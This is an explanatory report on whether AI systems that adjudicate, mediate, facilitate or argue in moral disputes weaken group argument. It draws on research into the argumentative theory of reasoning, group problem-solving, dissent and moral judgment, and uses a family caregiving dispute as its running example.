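# Does AI adjudication of moral disputes weaken the group argument that improves reasoning?

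## What does it mean for an AI to settle a moral dispute?

In group argument, people who disagree give each other reasons and answer the reasons they get back, as families do over money, juries over guilt, and town councils over where to put a road. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold, in their argumentative theory of reasoning, that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments for other people and to evaluate theirs. People who disagree about right and wrong can now also turn to chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose). They can ask an AI which of them is right, have it write something they could all accept, or let it chair the conversation. Such systems might strengthen group argument or replace it. Which of the two happens is partly a question for psychology, about how people reason, and partly one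 for philosophy, about what a person loses by accepting a moral answer on someone else's word.

Some people already consult AI during everyday arguments. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a paper on AI in romantic communication, quotes a Reddit complaint about a partner: "Every time we argue, the first thing he does is ask ChatGPT."

Suppose three siblings have a mother who now needs daily help. Helen lives in the flat above her mother's and has done nearly all the care for two years. Paul lives abroad, earns well and sends money every month, which he regards as his share. Nora, whom their mother treated badly in childhood, visits at Christmas and thinks she owes no more. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether living close creates a duty, whether payment can fulfil one, and whether a bad childhood cancels it.

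### One dispute, handled five ways

Suppose they argue it out at the kitchen table. Helen says that she has given up her evenings for two years and that the others should take on some of the work. Paul objects that she lives upstairs without paying rent. Helen answers that she would pay rent tomorrow if somebody else got up at three in the morning. Paul had not thought about the nights, so he drops the claim that his money covers everything and offers to pay for a night carer and to come for August. This exchange contains the four steps of group argument: stating a reason, hearing an objection, answering it, and revising. It can also go wrong at any of these steps, for example if Nora leaves the room before anyone has heard her.

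Now suppose Helen instead types her account into a chatbot and asks whether Paul is shirking, and it says he is. The chatbot is acting as an adjudicator, an AI that someone asks to say which side of a dispute is right, and its answer is a verdict.

Adjudication can leave room for argument. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, defined it by how the affected parties take part. Each is assured a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, and the decision must itself be rationally defensible. Litigants in a court still argue, but they have to persuade the judge and need not persuade each other. Fuller contrasted this with the judge at an agricultural fair, who may rule impartially without hearing from anybody. For Paul and Nora, Helen's chatbot is more like the fair judge than the court, and everything it knows about the case also came from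 Helen. If all three siblings wrote out their cases and then read each other's, the process would be more like Fuller's court and would preserve more of the argument.

Fuller also thought that judges are poorly suited to problems he called polycentric, in which every part of the answer changes what the other parts should be. His example was a bequest of paintings to two museums "in equal shares", where a museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. Similarly, when a family shares the care of a parent, Paul paying for a night carer changes how much Helen's weekends and Nora's absence should count. Two sides have something definite to argue about if the question is whether Paul was wrong to miss the hospital meeting, but not if it is who should do what from now on. Fuller remarked that a judge with a case of the second kind would be tempted to mediate.

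People sometimes consult an AI about a quarrel without asking for a verdict. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests that cast the AI as an "evaluator", which supplies the judgment, from requests that cast it as a "deliberator", which lays out considerations and perspectives without deciding between them. One of the paper's examples of an evaluator request is "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" Asking what perspectives different people might have on the boundary would be a deliberator request. Helen could ask the same program either question, but it would be adjudicating only if she asked the first.

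A mediator, by contrast, helps parties try to reach a settlement but has no authority to impose one, according to UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. This report uses "AI mediator" more narrowly, to mean an AI that drafts a position the disputing parties might all accept and does not rule on who is right. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use the word in much this way in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, with Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine as their example. Each sibling would write a paragraph for the AI, which would return a draft ("We agree that money counts as care but does not replace presence"). The siblings would criticise the draft, and the AI would rewrite it.

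The siblings might never talk to each other during this process. This arrangement, in which each party communicates only with the mediator, is called caucus mediation. Human mediators use it too, but not for everything. According to Folberg, in *Essentials of Mediation*, parties who are bargaining over money usually spend most of the time apart while the mediator shuttles between them, whereas a mediator is more likely to bring people together for long stretches when they want to repair a relationship. Tessler and colleagues see the same trade-off in AI mediation. People who write privately may be franker, but the format does little to build trust, empathy or reciprocity. It also limits the argument itself, because Paul never hears Helen's remark about three in the morning as an objection to *him* and at most sees a trace of it in the wording of a draft. And because the AI does the revising,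 the text can improve without changing what any of the three siblings think.

An AI facilitator interferes least. It manages or prompts a discussion in which people still address one another, for example by noticing that Nora has not spoken or asking Paul to reply to the point about the nights. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes an online platform where AI flags possibly toxic contributions to human supervisors, who decide whether to step in. The siblings still take all four steps themselves. The AI influences who takes them and when, a real power that a chairperson also has.

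In the last case, Helen argues alone with an AI opponent, which takes Paul's side for an hour at her request. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a prototype of such an opponent, CONSIDER, in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* It covers topics such as abortion and immigration. CONSIDER gets the user to state and confirm a position, then has a separate AI agent write a fixed profile of an opposing view before the disagreement begins. They fix the profile in advance because a view that took shape during the conversation might drift towards the user's own wording. Helen practises every step of group argument this way, but Paul practises none. The dissent is also not authentic, in the sense of coming from someone who holds the opposing view. The AI can produce good reasons for Paul's position, but it cannot produce a reason that Paul has kept to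 himself.

| Arrangement | Stating a reason | Hearing an objection | Answering it | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings argue it out | To each other | From each other | To each other | Each sibling |
| AI adjudicator, consulted by one sibling | One sibling, to the AI | Not needed | Not needed | The asker accepts or rejects the verdict |
| AI mediator, siblings apart | Each sibling, to the AI | Indirectly, through the draft | By criticising the draft | The AI revises the text |
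| AI facilitator | To each other, with prompts | From each other | To each other | Each sibling |
| AI opponent | One sibling, to the AI | From the AI | To the AI | One sibling |

Real products mix these roles, and a single conversation can move between them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues instead sort the tools by who talks to whom: many users together, one user alone, or a hybrid in which people interact and an AI synthesises what they write. This is a sensible way to describe software, but it puts Helen's verdict and her sparring partner in the same class, even though she can skip the argument once she has a verdict and has to rehearse it with a sparring partner.

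### The worry, link by link

The fear that AI will weaken moral reasoning by settling disputes consists of at least five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Group argument improves reasoning.
2. The improvement extends to moral questions.
3. The arguing causes it.
4. AI use removes the arguing.
5. The loss lasts.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Groups might reason better than individuals only on what psychologists call demonstrative problems, where a person can show that an answer is correct using knowledge the group shares. Arithmetic problems are like this, but nobody can demonstrate to Nora what she owes her mother, so the first link could hold while the second fails. The third can fail if people improve for some other reason, such as getting better information, having more time, or learning that others disagreed. An AI could provide all of these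 without any arguing.

The fourth link depends on what would have happened without the AI. If Helen's family would otherwise have talked honestly, her chatbot removes an argument. But many families never have that talk, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point to the social and emotional consequences that keep people away from divisive moral topics. A sibling who would otherwise have said nothing loses no argument by consulting an AI, and she may even start one by forwarding the verdict to her brother. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also worry about the opposite outcome, which they call displacement, where people come to prefer an AI that never takes offence to a brother who does. As for the fifth link, skipping one argument doesn't make someone lose a skill, so lasting damage would presumably require a habit of skipping them.

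Someone who gives each link an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier links are true, should give the whole chain about 33 per cent. But parts of the chain matter on their own. If only the last link fails, the siblings still lose something by using AI in the dispute at hand.

### Five outcomes

When researchers test the links, the outcomes they can easily measure are not always the ones the worry is about. They need to distinguish five outcomes: agreement, accuracy, attitude change, moral understanding and later unaided ability.

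Agreement is the extent to which the siblings end up holding the same position or endorsing the same text. It is easy to measure but is poor evidence of better reasoning. People may agree because they are tired, or because the wording is vague enough to cover all their views. Helen and Paul could also agree to leave everything to Nora while she is out of the room. Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" as it is used in linguistics and deliberative theory, to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. That may be all a family needs to draw up a rota, but it doesn't show whether anyone has thought better about the question. If each sibling privately asks the same chatbot and accepts the same answer, they agree completely without having argued at all. Good reasoning can also leave people further apart, for example when they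 realize that a quarrel they thought was about money is really about their childhood.

Accuracy is the match between what people conclude and the correct answer. It can be measured for parts of the siblings' dispute, such as what a night carer costs or what their mother has said she wants. The central moral question has no established answer to score against. A researcher who scores it anyway must choose a substitute, such as the opinion of an expert panel, and the score then measures agreement with that substitute.

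Attitude change is the difference between a person's earlier and later ratings. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues give the example of a person who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after a brief conversation with an AI. The ratings would be the same whether the person reconsidered, deferred to a source that sounded authoritative, or just got tired of the conversation.

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because a source one trusts holds it, without grasping the reasons. James Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, says more precisely that a person defers when someone else's belief becomes the basis that sustains their own. Suppose an AI tells Helen she is being unfair to Paul. She might grow less confident or suspend judgment, but she defers only if she switches to the AI's view because it is the AI's view. Fritz also considers someone who already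 thinks factory-farmed meat is wrong, meets an impressive ethicist who agrees, and from then on believes it purely on the ethicist's authority. An attitude scale would record no change, even though the basis of the belief has changed.

Moral understanding, in contrast to deference, is a grasp of why something is right or wrong that is good enough to explain it and to apply the reasons to new cases. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) divides it into six abilities. If Paul owes more than money because Helen handles the nights alone, and he understands this, he can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in his own words. He can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason when given the conclusion. He can also do both in a similar case, such as when his wife's father falls ill and her brother starts sending cheques. Hills holds that people acquire these abilities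 through practice, and usually not by being told the answer. In her account, however, a person who weighs advice or talks a problem through is exercising understanding. The same paragraph from a chatbot could therefore serve Paul as advice or as something to defer to, depending on what he does with it.

Her definition complicates testing. Nobody can understand why a falsehood is true, so researchers who credit Paul with moral understanding have already taken a side on what he owes. They could run a more modest test of whether he can explain and extend the reasons for his view, whatever it is.

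Later unaided ability is how well people can handle a new moral question without the AI. It overlaps with understanding but also includes skills that Hills's list doesn't require, such as answering an objection from an angry sister. Cheng and colleagues worry that people who hand over the work of forming and revising their beliefs may lose the ability to do it themselves, but they say they do not measure this. Measuring it is hard because researchers would have to follow up long after the conversation ended, for example by bringing Helen, Paul and Nora back a year later, without their phones, and asking them what to do about the house.

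## Do people reason better when they argue in groups?

People reason much better on some kinds of problems when they argue in groups. The clearest evidence comes from logic and arithmetic puzzles, where researchers know the right answer and can compare how many people find it alone with how many find it after discussion. The cause of the improvement is harder to establish.

### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

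The argumentative theory starts from the fact that people gain a great deal from what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or lying. A listener can protect herself by believing only people she trusts, but she then misses true and useful things that others could have told her. According to Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011), a speaker who can't rely on her own authority can offer an argument instead. She can begin from premises the listener already accepts and show that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. The listener can then check the argument and needs to trust the speaker less. Mercier and Sperber think that both sides benefit on average, and that this is why the ability to find and evaluate reasons evolved.

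Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), makes different predictions about speaking and listening. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for arguments against her own view, so people should mostly produce arguments for their own side, a tendency psychologists call myside bias or confirmation bias. Speakers should also be lazy, offering a passable argument and waiting to hear what is wrong with it, because there are too many possible objections to prepare for them all. When Paul told his sisters that his money covered his share, he hadn't thought about the nights. Letting Helen answer took far less effort than spending an evening imagining what she might say.

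Listeners should be more careful than speakers. They have a reason to reject bad arguments, particularly for conclusions they dislike, but also to accept good ones from an opponent, since otherwise they would gain nothing by listening. So when Helen and Paul disagree, each looks for flaws in the other's case. Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, describe this as a division of cognitive labour. Each person's bias would mislead them if they thought alone, but in a group with opposing biases everyone hears arguments for both sides.

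The theory therefore predicts good results when people disagree and talk to each other. Someone who reasons alone about a view she already holds will mostly collect support for it, and a group whose members agree will do the same. Reading an argument without being able to reply falls somewhere in between. If the reader thinks of an objection, nobody answers it, so she may keep her view. Mercier's example is flu vaccination, where written messages have largely failed to persuade people but discussions with experts have raised support significantly.

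Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier used a trick to test whether people judge arguments differently as listeners than as speakers. Participants gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged what they took to be other people's arguments, one of which was really their own. Of those who believed this argument was someone else's, 56 per cent rejected it in one experiment and 58 per cent in another. According to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, about half of the participants noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. They tended to have done well on the problems, so the result may partly reflect people who weren't paying much attention.

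Listeners may also be able to judge an argument separately from the person who makes it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that people rated equally strong arguments similarly whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. They call the result preliminary, and they expect trust to affect how hard people try to understand an argument in the first place.

### Four cards and a rule

The most famous demonstration uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards does someone have to turn over to test the rule?

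The answer is the E and the 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the K could break it, because the rule doesn't cover consonants. The 4 is tempting but wrong, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

For *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to students alone and in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) summarises the results: about 10 to 20 per cent of people solve the task alone, and 70 to 80 per cent did so in the groups. Later studies found smaller gains. The success rate rose from 9 to 50 per cent in one and from 20 to 63 per cent in another, according to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024).

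Some of the gain follows from arithmetic. Suppose that 15 per cent of people can solve the task alone and that groups of five are formed at random. The chance that all five members fail is 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent, so about 56 per cent of groups contain at least one solver. If solvers always convinced their groups, all of these groups would get the answer right without anyone working out anything new during the discussion.

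If a group picked one member at random to answer for everybody, it would be right 15 per cent of the time. If it took a vote and needed three correct votes out of five, it would be right less than 3 per cent of the time, much worse than its average member. It can reach 56 per cent only if one member with the correct answer always convinces the other four. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins".

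Arguing in groups improves reasoning only if the correct answer can be demonstrated. *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) sets out four conditions for this. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

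Moshman and Geil's groups did better than the predicted 56 per cent, which suggests that discussion also helped some groups find an answer that no member had beforehand. The gap is weak evidence by itself because the prediction depends heavily on how many people can solve the task alone. It is 41 per cent if a tenth can and 67 per cent if a fifth can. The later study's rise from 20 to 63 per cent can be explained without this extra effect, since "truth wins" alone predicts 59 per cent for groups of four and 67 per cent for groups of five. To find out whether groups discover new answers, researchers have to record what each member thought before the discussion.

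### Arguments or confidence?

Trouche and colleagues did record it. They mainly wanted to rule out another explanation of "truth wins", that people who are right also tend to sound sure of themselves and groups follow whoever sounds surest. An earlier study by Zarnoth and Sniezek had found evidence for this in pairs working on easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did.

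In the first two experiments by Trouche and colleagues, participants did not hear a confident speaker. They solved a problem and then read a short printed argument for a different answer, which another participant had given. In one problem, someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. Participants had to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. In 18 of 40 cases, people who had been wrong switched to the right answer after reading an argument for it. In 35 cases, people who had been right read an argument for the wrong answer, and none of them switched.

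The second experiment used a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading this argument, and 62 of those could then justify the new answer. People who had been very confident in the wrong answer were as likely to change as people who had been unsure. The researchers also gave the same argument for a reworded puzzle in which it no longer worked, and only 1 of 26 people was persuaded.

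In the third experiment, Swiss students worked on the Linda puzzle alone, then in groups of three to five, then alone again on two new puzzles. The share with the right answer rose from 22 per cent to 63 per cent after discussion. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had solved the puzzle beforehand, and all 11 groups ended up with the right answer. In five of these, one person convinced the others, who had all agreed on a wrong answer. Three more groups solved the puzzle even though every member had started with a wrong answer, so groups can sometimes discover answers that no member had beforehand.

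The perfect score leaves out one group that the researchers excluded. It contained a solver but rejected her answer, arguing that widowed people and people in civil unions are neither clearly married nor clearly unmarried. The argument is good and excluding the group was reasonable, but the group's objection also shows how much "truth wins" depends on everyone accepting the terms of the puzzle.

Confidence did matter for one problem in the fourth experiment, with 10-year-olds in France. On two arithmetic problems, the child with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when other children were more confident. On the third, about a stamp collector who buys and sells the same stamp, groups that included a child with the right answer got it right in only 8 of 13 cases, and confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some children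 may have understood the problem but found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

The new puzzles at the end of these experiments are a rough test of understanding, because a student who had just gone along with her group would have no way to solve them. Of the 55 Swiss students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both new puzzles, so the other 24 had agreed to an answer they couldn't reproduce. In the French classes, the experimenter explained one problem instead of having the children discuss it. Between 55 and 57 per cent of the children could then solve a new version, compared with 23 to 39 per cent of those who had discussed it. Most of the difference arose because many groups never found the answer. In groups where the answer came up, 44 to 63 per cent of the children solved the new version, which was statistically indistinguishable from the success rate after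 an explanation.

This result complicates the third step in the worry about AI, that arguing causes the improvement. When a question had a correct answer and someone explained it well, listening gave children about as much understanding as arguing with classmates did, and more children gained that understanding. But the children heard the reasons along with the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have learned from the answer alone. It also doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

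### Talking, or only looking

Extra time, or just learning that others disagree, might also explain the gain. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) tested this with 226 first-year students in 12 groups. The students sat in a grid and worked alone on the bat-and-ball and Linda puzzles, writing down an answer every minute. After five minutes, six of the groups could discuss the puzzle with their neighbours. The other six could look at their neighbours' answers but had to stay silent.

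The right answer spread through the groups that talked. In the silent groups it spread a little or not at all, even though their members had time to think and could see that others disagreed. For these puzzles, at least, people needed to hear the reasons. In further experiments in the same paper, people passed written arguments along a chain, and the right answer wasn't lost along the way. Telling people that many others held it didn't help it spread, and attributing it to an authority helped only slightly.

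Reasons changed people's minds, and they may do so more often in conversation. In Trouche and colleagues' study, written arguments convinced 39 to 49 per cent of people who had been wrong, whereas groups always accepted the right answer to the Linda puzzle if at least one member had solved it. Conversation may account for the difference, since a speaker can rephrase an argument that has failed and answer objections. But the comparison is loose, because group members also had more time and more people explaining things to them.

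Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, used the method at a science festival in 11 French towns, with 1,958 visitors in 33 groups. People thought alone for five minutes and then talked with their neighbours for ten. Correct answers to the Linda puzzle rose from 12 to 84 per cent, and correct answers to a version of the bat-and-ball problem with a baguette and a sweet rose from 41 to 91 per cent. A majority had the right answer in only 2 of the 13 groups that worked on these puzzles before the discussion, and in all 13 afterwards. The study had no separate silent group, so its evidence for the effect of discussion is how much faster answers improved once people could talk. The 2017 experiment makes it more believable that discussion caused the improvement.

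Discussion helped less with factual questions. When asked how many goals players scored at the 2010 football World Cup (145), people were off by an average of 96 before discussion and 52 afterwards. When asked how many lifts the Empire State Building has (73), they were off by 55 before and 48 afterwards. In the World Cup groups, extreme guesses moved closer to the truth, but the average of everyone's guesses was no more accurate after discussion than before. Averaging the initial guesses would have given an equally good group estimate without any discussion. Mercier and Claidière also included two ethical questions, but these had no correct answers against which to measure improvement.

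How much groups improve on individuals depends heavily on the kind of problem. In the studies that Mercier collects, groups do up to about three times as well as individuals on demonstrative problems. The improvement is smaller but still useful, roughly 30 per cent or less, for detecting lies, forecasting events, diagnosing patients and deciding court cases. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked people in several countries to predict how well groups would do on Wason's task. Every sample guessed too low, including psychologists of reasoning and people who had just solved the task in a group. If people undervalue arguing this much, they may give it up easily when something quicker is available.

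### When groups go wrong

Groups can also reason badly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early research in social psychology often found disappointing results because members lost motivation or discussion pushed them to extremes. In a later chapter on argumentation, Moshman himself says that groups can be less rational than their members, and that much depends on the group's size and on respect for reasons and persons.

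Mercier's theory requires people to disagree and to share some incentive to argue constructively, if only that everyone would be better off with accurate beliefs. Helen and Paul both want their mother to be safe, which gives them something to reason about, but Paul loses money or holidays with every hour he concedes. The evidence on incentives is more mixed than the theory suggests. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced friendly discussion of Wason's task with auctions in which participants' interests conflicted. People learned as much from the auctions as others did from ordinary group discussion. The researchers credit the pooling of information and the feedback participants got from their payoffs. People can learn from such feedback that they are wrong, but most family disputes offer nothing like it.

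Group members may not disagree when they all share the same mistaken intuition. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students, alone or in groups of three to five, whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. Groups were better at recognising valid arguments, at 81 per cent against 68 per cent for individuals, but worse at spotting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. One such argument started from the premises that no writer is an actress and that some actresses are famous women, and concluded that there are writers who aren't famous women. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow. A likely explanation is that nobody in the group felt an urge to object, though Massolo and colleagues attribute the result to the way individuals process believable conclusions.

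People may also keep quiet about what they alone know. Suppose three colleagues are choosing between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. Ana has six strengths and Ben has four. All three colleagues know Ben's four strengths, but each knows only a different two of Ana's. Each counts four against two and prefers Ben, although they would prefer Ana if they pooled what they knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus showed in 1985 that groups in this position usually choose the wrong candidate because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already knows. Since the colleagues agree from the start, they see little need to look further.

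Conformity is a related danger. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after a row of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of their answers matched the actors'. By contrast, Trouche and colleagues found that lone solvers could win over groups that unanimously disagreed with them. An important difference is that the lone solvers had an argument their listeners could follow, whereas Asch's participants announced answers without giving reasons, and the actors had been told not to change theirs. Someone who is right but can't prove it may be closer to Asch's participants.

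The best-known objection to group discussion is that it can polarize people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme after talking. Moderately feminist women, for example, become more strongly feminist. Landemore and Mercier describe his two explanations. The first is that people want the others to think well of them, so they move towards what seems to be the group's norm. The second is that if most members lean one way, most of their arguments will too, so each member hears new reasons for what she already believed. Sunstein concluded that a group might do better to skip the discussion and take the median of its members' first opinions.

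Landemore and Mercier reply that these groups aren't really deliberating. They define deliberation as requiring at least two opposed points of view, with each side examining and answering the other's arguments. People who only add to each other's reasons don't meet this standard. They add that thinking alone wouldn't help, because a lone thinker has even fewer arguments, with the same slant.

The first part of this reply is nearly true by definition. If an exchange that goes badly doesn't count as deliberation, then deliberation can hardly fail, and a real committee can't always tell which kind of exchange it is having. Still, the reply leads to a testable prediction that giving a like-minded group more information shouldn't be enough to stop it from polarizing, since everyone will use the information to support the same side. The group needs someone who argues back. Sunstein's median would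 work well enough for the World Cup question but would do very badly on Wason's cards.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Landemore and Mercier mention that a group without a dissenter might appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the others. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared appointed advocates with authentic dissenters in two papers from 2001, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* and *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*.

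Groups that faced an authentic dissenter came up with more and better solutions, whereas people who faced an appointed advocate tended to think of further reasons for the view they had started with. The difference appeared even when the advocate really held the assigned position, apparently because the others saw the disagreement as a performance. People can treat an assigned objection as an exercise to get through, and the advocate can't change her mind in response to what they say, or at least has no need to. A colleague who sincerely thinks the group is making a mistake is harder to set aside. An appointed advocate may still be better than no opposition, since these comparisons mainly show that she is less helpful than a real dissenter.

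A dissenter can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile task, in which members had to pool their separate information to identify the best of four job candidates. Groups hardly ever found the best candidate when all three members initially favoured the same inferior one. They succeeded significantly more often when members initially favoured different candidates, even if nobody favoured the best one, and more often still if one member did. Disagreement made the groups discuss the case more intensively, which brought out facts that only one member knew.

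This benefit differs from "truth wins", where one person has the correct answer to a logic puzzle and convinces the others. In the hidden profiles, two people with wrong answers can help each other by refusing to agree, provided that the group's members together hold the facts they need.

### Did reasoning evolve for arguing?

A critic can accept all of these results and still reject Mercier and Sperber's claim about evolution, because showing that people reason well in arguments doesn't prove that reasoning evolved for arguing. Mercier and Sperber infer what reasoning is for from what it does well. They compare it with the human foot, which people use for both walking and running. The foot's shape suits walking better, so walking is probably its main function. In the same way, they say, a tendency to find arguments for one's own side helps with persuasion but hinders private thought.

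Jonathan Evans, a psychologist of reasoning, disagreed with Mercier and Sperber in a 2011 commentary titled *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing*. He and David Over had earlier proposed that conscious reasoning lets people deal with novelty and anticipate the future. Mercier and Sperber answer that this describes learning in general, and that people who reason alone about their intuitions tend to justify them more than correct them. A group of philosophers accepts that reasoning works best in company but thinks it evolved to increase knowledge, with groups sharing the work of finding arguments and checking for errors. Persuasion would then be the means to that end. The usual findings on group reasoning fit this account about as well as they fit Mercier and Sperber's.

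Other critics doubt that biological evolution explains much here. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, whose work Massolo and colleagues discuss, treats reasoning as a practice that people first carried out with each other and later learned to do in their heads. If arguing well is mostly a cultural skill, people who stop practising it have more to lose than if it is mostly an instinct. Mercier's review has evidence for both possibilities. When two people say which way a dog went, three-year-olds already prefer the one whose reason is that she saw it to the one who says it went that way because it did. But students who have spent a long time arguing with others go on to write more balanced essays, with better evidence and more of the other side's objections.

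## Does group argument improve moral judgment?

Arguing in groups can change people's moral judgments, but researchers have found little direct evidence that it improves them. They could count right answers to the puzzles about cards and prices, but a question such as what Nora owes her mother has no agreed answer. Mercier and Sperber's *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* (2017) acknowledges this difficulty, noting that if people had a clear moral benchmark, they would have no reason to argue.

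Mercier and Landemore (2012) think the results on logic puzzles still partly carry over to questions such as whether to raise the retirement age. They assume only that some political answers are better than others, even if nobody can check which. This modest assumption doesn't show that a group will find the better answer, because "truth wins" depends on someone being able to demonstrate the answer. Helen, for example, can't demonstrate to Paul that living upstairs creates no special duty.

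### Substitutes for an answer key

Researchers who want to measure moral improvement anyway have to use a substitute, such as how consistent a person's judgments are with one another. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American church notorious for picketing military funerals. She left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter questioned her about contradictions in her beliefs. She has said that their friendliness made her lower her guard, but that without the arguments she might never have changed her mind.

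Consistency is a weak test by itself because people can remove a contradiction by changing either their behaviour or their judgment. If Paul blames his wife's brother for sending cheques instead of visiting, but rarely visits his own mother, he can become consistent by visiting her more often or by deciding that the brother's conduct is acceptable.

Another substitute is whether people respond to good reasons and ignore bad ones, but somebody has to decide which reasons are good. Kumar and May describe an experiment in which participants strongly agreed that one should always do whatever saves the most lives, then became less sure after reading about a surgeon who kills one person and uses his organs to save five. This looks like good reasoning, since the case is a real counterexample to the principle, but a committed utilitarian would say that the participants had given in to squeamishness.

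Educational psychologists have mostly measured moral judgment by stages of reasoning. In Lawrence Kohlberg's scheme, children first reason about punishment and self-interest, later about approval and law, and in some cases eventually about general principles. The scheme scores the reasons, not the conclusion, so Helen and Paul could disagree completely and both score well. Its critics, most famously the psychologist Carol Gilligan, objected that it ranks reasoning about justice above reasoning about care and relationships. If they are right, the scale is biased toward one side in a quarrel like the siblings'.

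The remaining substitute is hindsight, or comparing people's conclusions with a judgment that nearly everyone now shares. Children's conclusions can likewise be compared with the answer adults agree on. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children about John, who opens a door and breaks six cups that he couldn't have known were behind it, and David, who breaks one cup while trying to take sweets in his mother's absence. He asked them which boy was naughtier. When Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen repeated the experiment, most nine-year-olds chose John, who had done more damage. They then had pairs of children who disagreed talk it over. According to Mercier and Sperber, the pairs were five times more likely to end up thinking that David was naughtier.

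This is probably the closest thing to "truth wins" in the moral research. But it covers only questions that adults have stopped arguing about, and the children who chose David may have been repeating what their parents had taught them.

### Can reasons change a moral judgment?

Some psychologists doubt that moral arguments change anyone's mind. In 2001 Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and find reasons afterwards. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception and keep it secret. Participants gave an average of nine reasons each why this was wrong. The experimenter rebutted all of them, and most participants still judged it wrong.

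Mercier and Sperber accept half of this, agreeing that people reasoning alone are good at finding excuses. They cite an experiment from the 1970s in which students chose between two films on two screens. Students tended to prefer whichever film was not showing next to a person with leg braces. When both screens showed the same film, so students could not use their taste in films as an excuse, they were much less likely to avoid the seat next to that person. An opponent in an argument may have a similar effect by rebutting excuses one at a time.

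Kumar and May don't accept that other people's arguments are powerless. They say that a person may reasonably keep an intuition she can't defend on the spot, and that most moral beliefs are probably easier to shift than feelings about incest. They add that Haidt's participants may have had a good reason to condemn the siblings, who had taken a serious risk even though nothing went wrong.

Written arguments have mostly small effects. Kumar and May report that people pledged slightly more of a bonus payment to charity after reading a philosophical argument for giving. In another experiment, students in an ethics class studied an argument for either vegetarianism or charitable giving. Dining-hall records showed that the vegetarianism group bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks. These results support the idea that moral judgment responds to reasons, but they don't show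 that people need to argue with each other.

In 2017, Mercier and three other colleagues ran three studies of discussion itself. In one, they confirmed that arguments can change people's minds even on some emotionally charged moral questions, but in the other two they found no consistent effect of discussing such questions. Mercier and Claidière therefore expected discussion to have no systematic effect on answers to ethical questions when they later ran their experiment at the French science festival. They included two such questions as a control, asking how much money someone should get for losing a little finger at work and how much for learning that a restaurant meal had contained earthworms.

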